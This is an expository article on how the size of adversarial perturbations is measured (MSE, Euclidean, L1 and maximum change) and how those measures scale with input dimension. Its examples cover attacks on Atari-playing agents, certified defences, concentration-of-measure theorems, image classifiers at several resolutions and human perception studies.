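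Keras, another such library, works in a different order. According to Keras' *Losses*, it first averages the squared differences along the last axis of the array and then applies the chosen setting to those averages. For a 2 by 2 array in which every difference is 1, the squared error sum is 4, but the "sum" setting returns 2. The result therefore depends on the array's layout. For one Atari observation in an 84 by 84 by 4 array, "sum" returns a quarter of the squared error sum. With the frames first, as 4 by 84 by 84, it returns one eighty-fourth of that sum, and with all 28,224 values in one row, it returns the MSE.

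Programs usually process observations in batches, and PyTorch's mean divides by the number of observations as well as by n. For a batch of 32 Atari inputs, the divisor is 903,168. The extra division doesn't matter if the program also averages the attack term over the batch, because both terms are then divided by 32. But if the program sums the attack term and averages the penalty, doubling the batch size halves the penalty's relative influence, even though the stated weight stays the same.

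The simplest way to avoid this is to sum the squared changes within each observation and average only over observations. PyTorch's loss for KL divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell data from two probability distributions apart, has a setting for this called "batchmean". According to PyTorch's documentation, the ordinary mean does not return the true KL divergence. The squared-error loss has no such setting, so programmers have to do the division themselves, and readers have to check the code or ask.

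### A limit for each step or for the whole episode

An agent receives a long series of observations, and a limit on changes can apply to each one or to all of them together. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) set one Euclidean limit, B, for a whole episode (one complete run of the task). They add up the squared changes to every value at every step, and the square root of the total may not exceed B.

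Setting one budget, B, for the whole episode amounts to treating the episode as one long observation, so √T, where T is the number of steps, plays the same part as √n. An attacker who moves every observation by the same distance can move each one by B/√T. Conversely, a limit of ε per step allows a total of ε√T. A round of the table-tennis video game Pong took about 100 steps in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. An episode budget of 1 therefore allows a distance of 0.1 at every step, or 1 at a single step, while a limit of 1 per step allows a total of 10.

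The choice matters because some steps affect the outcome more than others. In Pong, the player's action makes little difference while the ball is far away, but a large one as the ball reaches the paddle. Kumar and colleagues' own attack saves its perturbation budget for such moments. It targets a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future score from each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The attack alters an observation only if the resulting action would have a much lower estimated score than the best one. Under a limit per step, the attacker gains nothing by holding back in this way.

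Game-playing agents often see each frame several times, because every input contains the last few frames. Kumar and colleagues let the attacker alter a frame only when it is new, and the alteration stays in later inputs. They reason that an attacker may control what the agent sees but not its memory of earlier frames. The budget counts each altered frame once, whereas measuring each four-frame input separately would count the same alteration four times and double the Euclidean distance for the episode.

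The defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value the agent observes. If the agent wins with probability p when it has this noise but nobody attacks it, it wins with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) under any attack within the budget B, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If B equals σ, an agent that wins 90% of rounds without an attack would win at least 61% under one.

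This formula contains neither n nor T. In the worst case that the proof constructs, the attacker uses the entire budget on one number in the first step. The guarantee is therefore very general, but the same B covers smaller changes per pixel as images grow and games lengthen. Over 100 steps of Pong, with 7,056 new pixel values per step, a budget equal to σ covers a change of only σ/840 per pixel if the change is spread evenly.

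The guarantees were still useful in two of the four tasks, one-round Pong and Cartpole (in which the agent balances a pole on a cart and observes four numbers per step). In both, the defended agent's guaranteed average score was higher than the score an undefended agent achieved under attack. Kumar and colleagues also tried full games of Pong and found that the guarantees did not scale with the length of the game.

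Later work on guarantees often keeps the shared budget. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) both define it in the same way, and the second paper also considers budgets on the sum of absolute changes (the L1 norm). Li and colleagues tested budgets between 0 and 1 on a simulated spacecraft landing. If a landing took 400 steps, an even share of a budget of 1 would be 0.05 per step under the Euclidean norm but only 0.0025 under the L1 norm, because the L1 budget is divided by the number of steps instead of its square root. Their agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed scores than risk-neutral ones, mainly at the larger budgets, so a reader who misjudges what counts as a large budget could also misjudge how much that training helps.

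### Three meanings of ε for the same Atari input

The symbol ε can refer to different quantities in two papers, even when both attack the same kind of input and limit every step. Huang and colleagues set the L2 limit to ε√n and the L1 limit to εn, so changing every value by ε exactly reaches either limit, whatever the size of the input.

Huang and colleagues tested four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms, with up to three well-performing policies for each combination. In many cases, changing each value by at most 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Across 28,224 values, that is a Euclidean distance of at most 0.168. The distance of 0.2, which looked negligible per pixel, is larger than that. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, and they note that it disappears when the image is converted to 8 bits. An attacker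 would therefore need access to the numbers after that conversion, which is a substantial assumption about the system.

The attacks also worked, though less well, when the attacker computed them on a different policy for the same game. DQN agents were the most vulnerable of the three kinds, particularly to small changes across all pixels.

For a given ε, the L1 attack did the most damage, but the same ε also allowed it a larger change in Euclidean distance. With ε = 0.001, its budget of 28.2 is enough to change 28 pixels by the full range from 0 to 1. That perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 5.3, roughly 32 times that of the uniform change with the same ε. In one Pong example, the L1 attack added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed.

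Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, set the Euclidean limit by multiplying ε by n instead of by √n. Their input is again four 84 by 84 frames with values from 0 to 1, so the limit is 84 × 84 × 4 × ε. Their usual ε of 0.0001 allows a distance of 2.82, which is an RMS change of 0.017, or about 4 grey levels out of 255. This limit is looser than the one Huang and colleagues get from an ε of 0.001, even though the ε is ten times smaller.

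A third convention defines ε as the Euclidean distance itself, with no scaling. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) uses this convention and illustrates its attacks on Pong with an L2 example at ε = 2.4 and a maximum-change example at ε = 0.03. The first has an RMS change of 0.014. The second can have a Euclidean length of up to 5.04, so the two examples show perturbations of rather different sizes.

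| Convention for the L2 limit | Euclidean limit | Limit at ε = 0.0001 | RMS change at ε = 0.0001 | ε for a distance of 2.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ε√n | 0.0168 | 0.0001 | 0.0168 |
| Tretschk and colleagues | εn | 2.82 | 0.0168 | 0.0001 |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | ε | 0.0001 | 0.0000006 | 2.82 |

### Steering Pong agents towards a new goal

Tretschk and colleagues wanted to make agents pursue a goal the attacker chose, which is harder than making them lose. They placed an ATN, Baluja and Fischer's kind of perturbation network, in front of the victim. They replaced Baluja and Fischer's distance penalty with a hard limit, enforced by projection and clipping. They trained the ATN and the victim as if they were a single agent with a new reward, but froze the victim's weights so that only the ATN learned.

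The new reward was one point each time the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's end of the screen, whether or not the opponent returned it. Tretschk and colleagues used a separate ATN for each of eight victims: three ready-made agents from OpenAI and five they had trained themselves. Without interference, the victims scored about 100 of these points in 40,000 frames by accident while playing to win. Under attack, they scored far more and matched agents that had learned the new goal from scratch.

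Tretschk and colleagues say that the perturbations at this setting are visible but "would not interfere with a human player". This remark describes their sample pictures and is not the result of a test with players. They do not claim that the perturbations are invisible, although a reader who saw only "ε = 0.0001" might assume so.

They also varied the limit, ε. The new score rose as ε went from 0 to 0.00001, a distance of 0.28. Above 0.0001 the results became more erratic, which they attribute to unstable training. The best possible attack can't get worse when the limit rises, because every perturbation allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one. Poor results at a large limit therefore show a weakness in the search for an attack rather than robustness.

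The same paper is unclear about the units of ε. Its comparison attack uses ε = 0.00001, described as a "perturbation norm". In the formula for that attack, ε is the change to each value, which would make the Euclidean distance 0.0017. If the scaling by n applies here too, the distance is 0.28, which is 168 times as large.

### Erasing the ball

A distance of 2.82 also allows large changes to a few pixels instead of faint noise. The following example is hypothetical and does not describe what the trained networks did. Suppose the ball in Pong covers four pixels in each frame and differs from the background by 0.5. The attacker paints over it with the background color in all four frames, which changes 16 values by 0.5 each. The squared errors sum to 16 × 0.25 = 4, so the Euclidean distance is 2 and the MSE is 4 / 28,224, or about 0.00014. The perturbation is well within the limit, but the agent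 can no longer see the ball.

Also drawing a false ball elsewhere in all four frames would raise the sum of squared errors to 8 and the distance to 2.83, just over the limit of 2.82. A slightly fainter false ball would keep the distance within the limit.

Suppose the attacker instead changes every pixel by 0.0119, some up and some down. This perturbation also has a squared error sum of 4, a Euclidean distance of 2 and an MSE of 0.00014. Each pixel changes by about 3 grey levels, but the ball still differs from the background by about 127, so a player still has all the information it needs. Of the five measures, only the maximum change differs between the two cases. It is 0.5 for the erased ball and 0.0119 for the noise.

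An agent that misses the ball because of the noise has made an error that a better policy could avoid, but if the perturbation erases the ball, even an excellent player would have to guess, perhaps from the movements of the opponent's paddle. A test that allows a distance of 2 at every step includes both kinds of perturbation, so a low worst-case score doesn't by itself show that the policy is fragile. To play well under every perturbation within that distance, a Pong agent would have to play well without seeing the ball.

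The low MSE comes mostly from the empty background. If the agent received four numbers instead of pixels (the two coordinates of the ball and the heights of the two paddles), an attacker could make the ball's position useless by shifting both coordinates by half the width of the field. The agent loses track of the ball in both cases, but the shift has an MSE of 0.125, almost 900 times that of the erased ball, and a Euclidean distance of 0.71, about a third of the erased ball's.

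### What a paper has to state

To interpret a reported distance, a reader needs to know how many values the observation contains, their range, whether the formula takes a sum or a mean, and whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole episode. Tretschk and colleagues' limit, for example, is a Euclidean distance of 2.82 for each input of 28,224 values between 0 and 1, applied separately at each step. If the pixels ran from 0 to 255, the same distance would be an RMS change of about a sixtieth of a grey level. If the limit covered 100 steps together, spreading the change evenly would allow a distance of 0.28 per step. If 2.82 were an MSE, no perturbation could reach it, because values between 0 and 1 cannot have an MSE above 1.

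## Why a small mean squared error can be enough in high dimensions

The simplest case is a linear classifier. It multiplies each value of the observation by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses between two labels according to whether the total, called the score, is above or below zero. If v is the list of weights, a perturbation of Euclidean length r has the largest effect when it points along v, as with the slopes g earlier, and it then changes the score by r times the length of v. A perturbation with RMS change s has length s√n, so it can change the score by as much as

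s × √n × length of v

Suppose v has length 1 and s is 0.01, so the MSE is 0.0001. For a 28 by 28 digit, n = 784 and the score can change by 0.01 × 28 = 0.28. A 64 by 64 colour picture has three values per pixel, so n = 12,288 and the score can change by 0.01 × 110.9 = 1.11. Random noise with the same RMS change typically moves the score by only about 0.01 in both cases, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. An attacker who chooses every sign to push the same way can move the score about 28 times as far as noise does on the digit and 111 times as far on the picture.

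Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument in 2014 to explain adversarial examples in neural networks, which they thought behave almost linearly near any given input. In their version, the effect grows in proportion to n instead of √n because they assumed that the typical weight stays the same size as n grows, which makes v longer. The table compares three assumptions about the weights. In each case, v has length 1 at n = 784, where the largest change is 0.28.

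| What happens to the weights as n grows | Length of v at n = 12,288 | Largest change in score at RMS change 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight keeps its size | 3.96 | 4.39 |
| v keeps its length | 1 | 1.11 |
| Each weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n | 0.25 | 0.28 |

In the last row, someone enlarges a picture by copying its pixels and divides each weight equally among the copies. The classifier computes the same score as before, and the extra dimensions do not help the attacker.

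The attacker also has to overcome the unaltered observation's score. The distance to the point where the label flips is the size of that score divided by the length of v. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) finds that small perturbations are possible when the score is much smaller than the length of v. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that if weights and pixels keep their typical sizes, the original score also grows in proportion to n, so the perturbation's relative effect stays constant.

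They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s, at the usual 28 pixels a side and enlarged to 200. A linear classifier made 2.7% errors at both sizes. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they had to move the images by a Euclidean distance of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Those distances are RMS changes of 0.164 and 0.155, so the change needed per pixel was almost the same with 51 times as many dimensions.

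Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes of 100 by 100 pictures for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, so a small MSE isn't always enough, even in 10,000 dimensions. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary. This takes an MSE of 0.125 and leaves a picture that people also see as halfway between the classes.

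### Networks with random weights

Training usually starts from random weights, scaled so that signals neither shrink nor grow too much as they pass through the network. For a neuron with n inputs, the weights are then typically about 1/√n in size, so the Euclidean length of the neuron's weight vector is roughly the same for any n, as in the middle row of the table.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that deep networks scale in the same way before training. The Euclidean length of the gradient (the list of slopes of the loss along each input value) does not depend on n. The largest first-order rise in the loss therefore grows as √n at a fixed RMS change but stays constant at a fixed Euclidean distance.

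The proof assumes that weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, that weights in different layers are independent, and that weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated. It also assumes that each neuron's activation function, which passes positive signals and blocks negative ones, blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. The result on individual pixels also requires every pixel to reach the output through the same pattern of connections. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, nearly satisfy this requirement except at the edges. The theorem does not cover networks with shortcut connections that skip layers, and averaging neighbouring values inside a network makes the gradients smaller than the theorem predicts.

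Training changes the weights and breaks these assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also ran experiments. They enlarged images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained separate networks at each size. After ordinary training, vulnerability still increased with image size, in line with a gradient measure that grew as √n. The copied pixels added no information, and a network could have averaged them back into the originals, but ordinary training did not produce networks that did this.

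Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from altered pictures, weakened the growth. Strong enough adversarial training eliminated it, at about the point where accuracy began to suffer. This suggests that at least part of the extra vulnerability comes from how people build and train networks and is not an unavoidable result of the number of pixels.

Later proofs agree that random networks have a roughly constant Euclidean distance to the boundary. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, showed that for very wide random networks and inputs with values of ordinary size, this distance stays at least roughly constant as n grows, apart from logarithmic factors. Relative to the length of the input, it shrinks as 1/√n. They attacked 200 random networks at ten points each for every input size, and the median distances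 followed the prediction. Training then made little difference to the distances for handwritten digits but cut those for CIFAR-10 pictures to roughly a third. (They measured the trained networks by the sum of absolute changes.)

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a small experiment with networks of two to eight layers trained to tell even digits from odd ones. With every digit rescaled to length 28, a gradient search usually found an adversarial version a few units away. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* extends the theory to random convolutional networks, proving that a single gradient step whose length does not depend on n flips the label with probability at least 95%. The proof requires a fixed number of layers that narrow towards the output, and smooth activation functions.

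The linear model seems to be a useful approximation for the size of the effect over the distances that attackers use, even if it is wrong about the details. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, the gradient at the original picture closely predicted vulnerability. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) does give evidence that trained networks aren't linear over these distances. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the paper found that the path from an ordinary picture to its adversarial version crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction. But a path can cross many pieces without its slope changing much.

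### The argument from concentration of measure

A different argument that small perturbations can be enough applies to every classifier, linear or not. In a simple example, the pictures are pure static, with every pixel an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the classifier labels a picture bright if its average pixel is above 0.5 and dark otherwise. The attacker flips the label by shifting every pixel by the difference between the average and 0.5. That difference is typically about 0.29/√n, which is 0.010 at n = 784 and 0.0026 at n = 12,288. The Euclidean distance between the original and shifted pictures is about 0.29 at both sizes, while two random pictures are about 11 apart at the smaller size and about 45 apart at the larger one.

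Nearly all such pictures have averages close to 0.5, so they lie close to the boundary. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the volume lies close to any region that fills at least half the space.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a theorem about classifiers. All possible pictures with n values between 0 and 1 form a cube with n dimensions and volume 1. The theorem assumes that the pictures of a class have a probability density on this cube that never exceeds some number U. The smallest possible U is 1, which is the value for static, where every part of the cube is equally likely. The theorem also assumes that the classifier labels every point of the cube and gives the class at most half of the volume.

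The rest is geometry. All the other labels together fill at least half the cube, so only a small part of the cube is further than a distance r from them. Correctly classified pictures that are safe from perturbations of size r must lie in that part. The class can put at most U times that volume of its probability there. A random picture from the class is therefore either misclassified already or within reach of another label with probability at least

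1 − U × e^(−πr²) / (2πr)

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, point out that the proof gives π, and they rewrite the bound in terms of the MSE by substituting r = √(n × MSE):

1 − U × e^(−π × n × MSE) / (2π√(n × MSE))

With U = 1 and an MSE of 0.0001, the bound is about 0.56 at n = 784 and 0.997 at n = 12,288. For a fixed MSE and a fixed U, it approaches 1 as n grows. But the first version of the formula does not contain n, so a Euclidean distance of 1.11 gives 0.997 in a cube with any number of dimensions. The dimension n enters only when that distance is converted to an MSE. The theorem therefore agrees with the results on random networks that a fixed Euclidean distance is enough, and this distance corresponds to a smaller MSE as n grows.

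The conclusion holds for every way of labelling the cube, including the correct one. If each point of the cube had a true label and U were 1, almost every picture would lie within 1.11 of a picture with a different true label. An attack that changed a picture's true label would not expose any error by the classifier. So the assumption that makes the bound strong is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that small changes never alter what a picture shows.

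### Real image classes fill very little of the cube

Neighbouring pixels in natural pictures tend to have similar values, so almost every point in the cube of possible pixel values is a picture that no camera will ever take. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that this gets more extreme as resolution rises, and that sharper pictures ought to make classification easier, so the problem must lie in the classifiers. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) similarly objects that if natural pictures all sit deep inside their class's region, the fact that most points of the region are near its edge doesn't help explain their adversarial examples.

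Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that highly concentrated classes can be relatively safe. To show the difference, they compared two image collections with about 3,000 dimensions each. With or without adversarial training, networks trained on the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to fool than networks trained on digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure how concentrated real classes are. For each class, they fitted a box around all its pictures, with sides along the directions in which the pictures vary most and least, and expressed the box's volume as e^(−λn). A larger λ means a smaller box for the same n. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. The averages for two other collections were between 0.82 and 2.70.

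If a class fits inside such a box, its density must reach at least e^(λn) somewhere. For the seeds at 64 by 64 pixels, where λ averaged 1.82, this minimum has more than 9,700 digits. The bound for an MSE of 0.0001 at that size drops to zero once U exceeds about 330. Even with the smallest average, λ = 0.80, the bound would be above zero only for an MSE above about 0.25, and an attacker can turn any picture completely grey with an MSE of 0.25 or less.

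The estimates of λ are rough. The method needs more images than dimensions, but the seed collection has only 300 per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. At 96 by 96 pixels there are 27,648 dimensions, so the fitted box is probably too thin in some directions, which would exaggerate the rise in λ. Even allowing for this, the bound is not useful, because λ would have to be below about 0.0005 for an MSE of 0.0001 to be informative at n = 12,288.

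If the bound is empty, the theorem doesn't prove that a photograph classifier must fail at a small MSE, so researchers have to test this with experiments. An empty bound doesn't show that robust classifiers exist either, since tightly packed classes could still lie very close to each other.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used three collections of colour pictures: VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 AI-generated pictures, which the classifier had to trace to one of ten image generators. They shrank each picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. "Resolution 400" means 400 by 400 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so n rises from 12,288 at resolution 64 to 480,000 at resolution 400, a factor of 39.

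At each resolution they trained four kinds of network: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image model. Each came in four versions, one undefended, one adversarially trained, one with JPEG compression applied to the input first, and one with denoising applied first, for 192 networks in all. The attack followed the gradient in small steps, with no effective limit on distance, and stopped as soon as the predicted label changed. The reported figure is the MSE within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the pictures the network had classified correctly.

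The table gives this figure for the most robust of the 16 networks at each resolution, along with the corresponding Euclidean distance.

| Resolution | n | VegSeed, MSE | VegSeed, distance | Food-30, MSE | Food-30, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.000667 | 2.86 | 0.000315 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 0.000100 | 2.22 | 0.000149 | 2.71 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.0000736 | 3.80 | 0.0000865 | 4.12 |
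| 400 | 480,000 | 0.0000432 | 4.55 | 0.0000566 | 5.21 |

From resolution 64 to 400, the MSE fell by a factor of 15 on VegSeed and almost 6 on Food-30. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension increases. But the Euclidean distance rose, by a factor of 1.6 on VegSeed and 2.6 on Food-30, so someone who used that measure would have concluded the opposite.

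The most robust VegSeed network was an EfficientNet at resolution 64 and a ResNet50 at the other three resolutions, so the first figure should be compared with the others cautiously. The adversarially trained ResNet50 needed an MSE of only 0.000242 at resolution 64. For the ResNet50 alone, the MSE fell by a factor of 5.6 and the distance rose by a factor of 2.6 as resolution increased, almost exactly as on Food-30.

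On ResynthDB, by contrast, the Euclidean distance fell for all four versions of ResNet50 and three of the four versions of MobileNet, so the attack on those seven became easier by either measure. For the undefended ResNet50, the MSE fell from 0.00000693 to 0.0000000526 and the distance from 0.29 to 0.16. For the adversarially trained MobileNet, the distance fell from 0.93 to 0.32.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when classification depends on weak cues. An image generator may well leave its traces in fine detail that shrinking the image to 64 pixels destroys. A network given the larger image can use that detail, and an attacker can alter it with only a small change to the image. This fits *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which attributes adversarial examples to patterns that help to predict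 the label but are fragile and make no sense to people.

The CLIP networks also suggest that something besides input size matters. They resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network receives the same number of values at all four resolutions. The MSE for the undefended version on VegSeed still fell tenfold, from 0.00000174 to 0.000000173. The finer detail in the pictures or the resizing itself could explain the drop.

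Forcing a particular wrong label took more distortion than forcing just any wrong label. On VegSeed, the MSE was 3.8 times as large at resolution 64, averaged over target labels, and 2.3 times as large at resolution 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the relative extra distortion goes to zero as n grows, but the proof assumes a bounded density, which their measurements rule out. On ResynthDB, the ratio was slightly higher at resolution 400 than at 64.

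### Which measure makes a fair comparison

Distances between pictures also grow with resolution. Two photographs are about √39, or 6.25, times as far apart at resolution 400 as at resolution 64, but on Food-30 the distance needed for an attack grew by a factor of only 2.6. The boundary therefore moved closer by a factor of about 2.4, relative to the distance between pictures of different dishes.

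Distances between pictures grow with resolution, which is another reason to prefer the RMS change when comparing across resolutions. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues supports this choice. They enlarged images of digits by copying each pixel into a b by b block. The Euclidean distance at which every possible classifier must fail then grows by exactly a factor of b, so the corresponding RMS change stays the same. One half of the proof constructs a classifier that averages each block back to a single pixel and passes the result to a low-resolution classifier. Averaging can't increase the RMS change, so defending a classifier is never fundamentally harder at the higher resolution.

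The same recipe can be applied to the 2026 results. If someone put a block-averaging step in front of the best Food-30 network for resolution 64 and gave it pictures at resolution 256, an attacker would still need an MSE of about 0.000315, apart from small differences in how the pictures are shrunk. The best network that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained at resolution 256 was fooled at 0.0000865. Geometry therefore doesn't require the lower figure, which reflects what training produced at that resolution.

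Shrinking pictures removes detail, and the networks at lower resolutions generally classified unaltered pictures less accurately. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this trade-off on photographs with a true resolution of 256 by 256. Adversarial training on the full-size pictures gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than adversarial training on shrunken ones. Shrinking real photographs is therefore a baseline that a good defence should beat.

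"Easier at higher resolution" fairly describes the Food-30 and VegSeed results if "easier" means a smaller change per pixel. The 15-fold fall in MSE on VegSeed is only a fourfold fall in the RMS change, and part of that fall comes from the change in network design.

The Euclidean distance is the better measure if the attacker's total resources don't grow with the size of the picture, or if a detector adds up evidence over all the values. A paper that compares systems with different n can avoid choosing between the two measures by dividing the attack's distance by the typical distance between observations from different classes, or for an agent, between observations that require different actions.

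### When the attacker controls only some of the values

An attacker often can't change the whole observation. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) tested perturbations confined to a subspace, with k of the n available directions. In some tests these directions were k randomly chosen pixel values, and in others they were random combinations of all the values. Each picture had a new random subspace. The attacks targeted a small network for handwritten digits, a larger one for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet50 for ImageNet photographs, where n is 150,528.

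With a Euclidean limit r, the success rate depended almost entirely on one number, r × √(k/n). Curves of success rate against this number nearly coincided for different values of k. With a limit on the maximum change instead, the corresponding number was that limit times k/n.

The linear model predicts both results. If the attacker can change only k of the n values, only the k matching weights matter. On average, k randomly chosen weights account for k/n of the squared length of v, so the vector they form is about √(k/n) times as long as v. The attacker therefore needs about √(n/k) times the Euclidean distance to achieve the same effect.

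An attacker who controls only a tenth of the values therefore needs a Euclidean distance about 3.2 times as large as one who controls them all. Each controlled value has to change about ten times as much, and the MSE over the full observation is ten times as large. Success rates fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

Godfrey and colleagues think this supports the view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour in high dimensions. They note that, under the formula of Shafahi and colleagues, success under a Euclidean limit would not depend on k. They do not claim that the formula contradicts their findings, because it comes from a series of inequalities and was meant to show that adversarial examples exist, not how often an attack succeeds.

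The rule holds for random subspaces and image classifiers, but it can be badly wrong for an agent. Suppose a robot's policy receives 50 readings and an attacker controls five of them. By the rule, the attacker needs about 3.2 times the distance that an attack on all 50 would need. If those five readings give the position of the object the robot is reaching for, they may account for most of the policy's sensitivity, and the attacker would need hardly any extra distance. If they measure the temperature of the motors, the attack may fail at any distance.

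## Whether a small distance means that people see no difference

Papers that report a small distance often add that the perturbation is imperceptible. This can mean that people can't tell the original from any picture within that distance, or that every picture they can't tell from the original lies within it. An attacker who limits the distance to avoid notice relies on the first claim, while a defender who tests only within that limit, hoping to cover every change people would miss, relies on the second.

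A few edits to a 64 by 64 greyscale picture, with values between 0 and 1, contradict both claims.

| Edit | MSE | Euclidean distance | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift black and white stripes, each four pixels wide, by one pixel | 0.25 | 32 | The same stripes |
| Paint the striped picture uniformly grey | 0.25 | 32 | No stripes |
| Rotate the stripes by one degree | 0.026 | 10.3 | Almost the same stripes |
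| Brighten every pixel by 0.04 | 0.0016 | 2.56 | A slightly brighter picture |
| Raise or lower every pixel by 0.04 at random | 0.0016 | 2.56 | Grain on a plain sky, little change on grass |
| Erase a black decimal point of 2 by 2 pixels from a white price tag | 0.00098 | 2 | 15 instead of 1.5 |

The one-pixel shift changes one column in four by the full range, and the grey paint changes every column by half the range, so the two have the same MSE. Removing the decimal point produces only a sixteenth of the distance that shifting the stripes does, but it changes the meaning, much as erasing the ball did in Pong.

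Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, made a similar comparison with a photograph of Albert Einstein, on the 0-to-255 scale. The table shows eight of their altered versions. SSIM and CW-SSIM, explained below, are similarity measures on which an unaltered picture scores 1.

| Change to the photograph | MSE | SSIM | CW-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 309 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Contrast stretch | 306 | 0.928 | 0.938 |
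| Blur | 308 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Random noise | 309 | 0.576 | 0.814 |
| Small clockwise rotation | 577 | 0.551 | 0.916 |
| Zooming out slightly | 694 | 0.505 | 0.925 |
| Small shift to the right | 871 | 0.404 | 0.933 |

The first five have almost the same MSE, equivalent to an RMS change of about 17.6 grey levels, but their visual quality differs greatly. The last three have about two to three times that MSE but lose hardly any perceived quality. Many papers convert the MSE into a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), 10 log₁₀(L²/MSE), where L is the range of the values. The PSNR is about 23 decibels for all of the first five, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

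Small shifts and rotations can also fool classifiers. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, cite a slightly moved photograph of a dog that a network classified as a cat, and one of a horse that it classified as a truck. Each photograph had 3,072 values, of which at least 3,010 changed. The Euclidean distance between the original and the moved photograph was at least 15.83, where the maximum possible was 55.43. Defences built for small distances fail against such pictures.

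Conversely, handwritten digits that people read differently can be a small distance apart. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of digits with different labels, leaving out 1s because many of them look like 7s. One pair, a 7 and a 9, is only 3.21 apart. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues changed digits by 0.25 per pixel, which can add up to a distance of 7, and the digits stayed readable.

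### What the squared sum leaves out

The MSE depends only on the sizes of the individual changes. Wang and Bovik describe four things it leaves out and illustrate each with pictures.

The arrangement of the differences between two images can affect how visible they are without changing the MSE. In one demonstration, noise was added to a photograph. The pixels of the clean version were then sorted by brightness, which turned it into a smooth gradient, and the pixels of the noisy version were rearranged in the same way. This moved the differences without changing their values, so the MSE stayed the same, but the noise was much more obvious on the gradient.

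The MSE also does not account for how a change relates to the picture it is added to. Wang and Bovik added the same error image to two photographs. The error matched the pattern of the first photograph and did much less visible damage there than in the second.

The signs of the changes also affect what viewers see. Adding 20 grey levels to every pixel brightens a picture, while randomly adding or subtracting 20 at each pixel makes it grainy, even though both changes have an MSE of 400.

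Finally, MSE weights every pixel equally. When Wang and Bovik spread noise evenly over a portrait, it looked severe on the face and other smooth areas but was almost invisible in patterned ones. Detail in a picture hides changes near it, an effect vision researchers call masking. Noise confined to the grass in a landscape can therefore go unnoticed, even if noise with the same MSE would be obvious in the sky.

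Cubing the changes instead of squaring them, or taking only the largest change, doesn't solve any of these problems. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) concludes that no single norm of this kind can explain every aspect of how people judge similarity.

### When people misread the picture

Sharif and colleagues tested the first claim with 399 online participants, who picked the best of ten labels for each picture. One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw pictures altered to fool a network, and a third saw pictures altered by about the same amount to fool both a network and people. The table shows how often each group chose the correct label.

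| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4% to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
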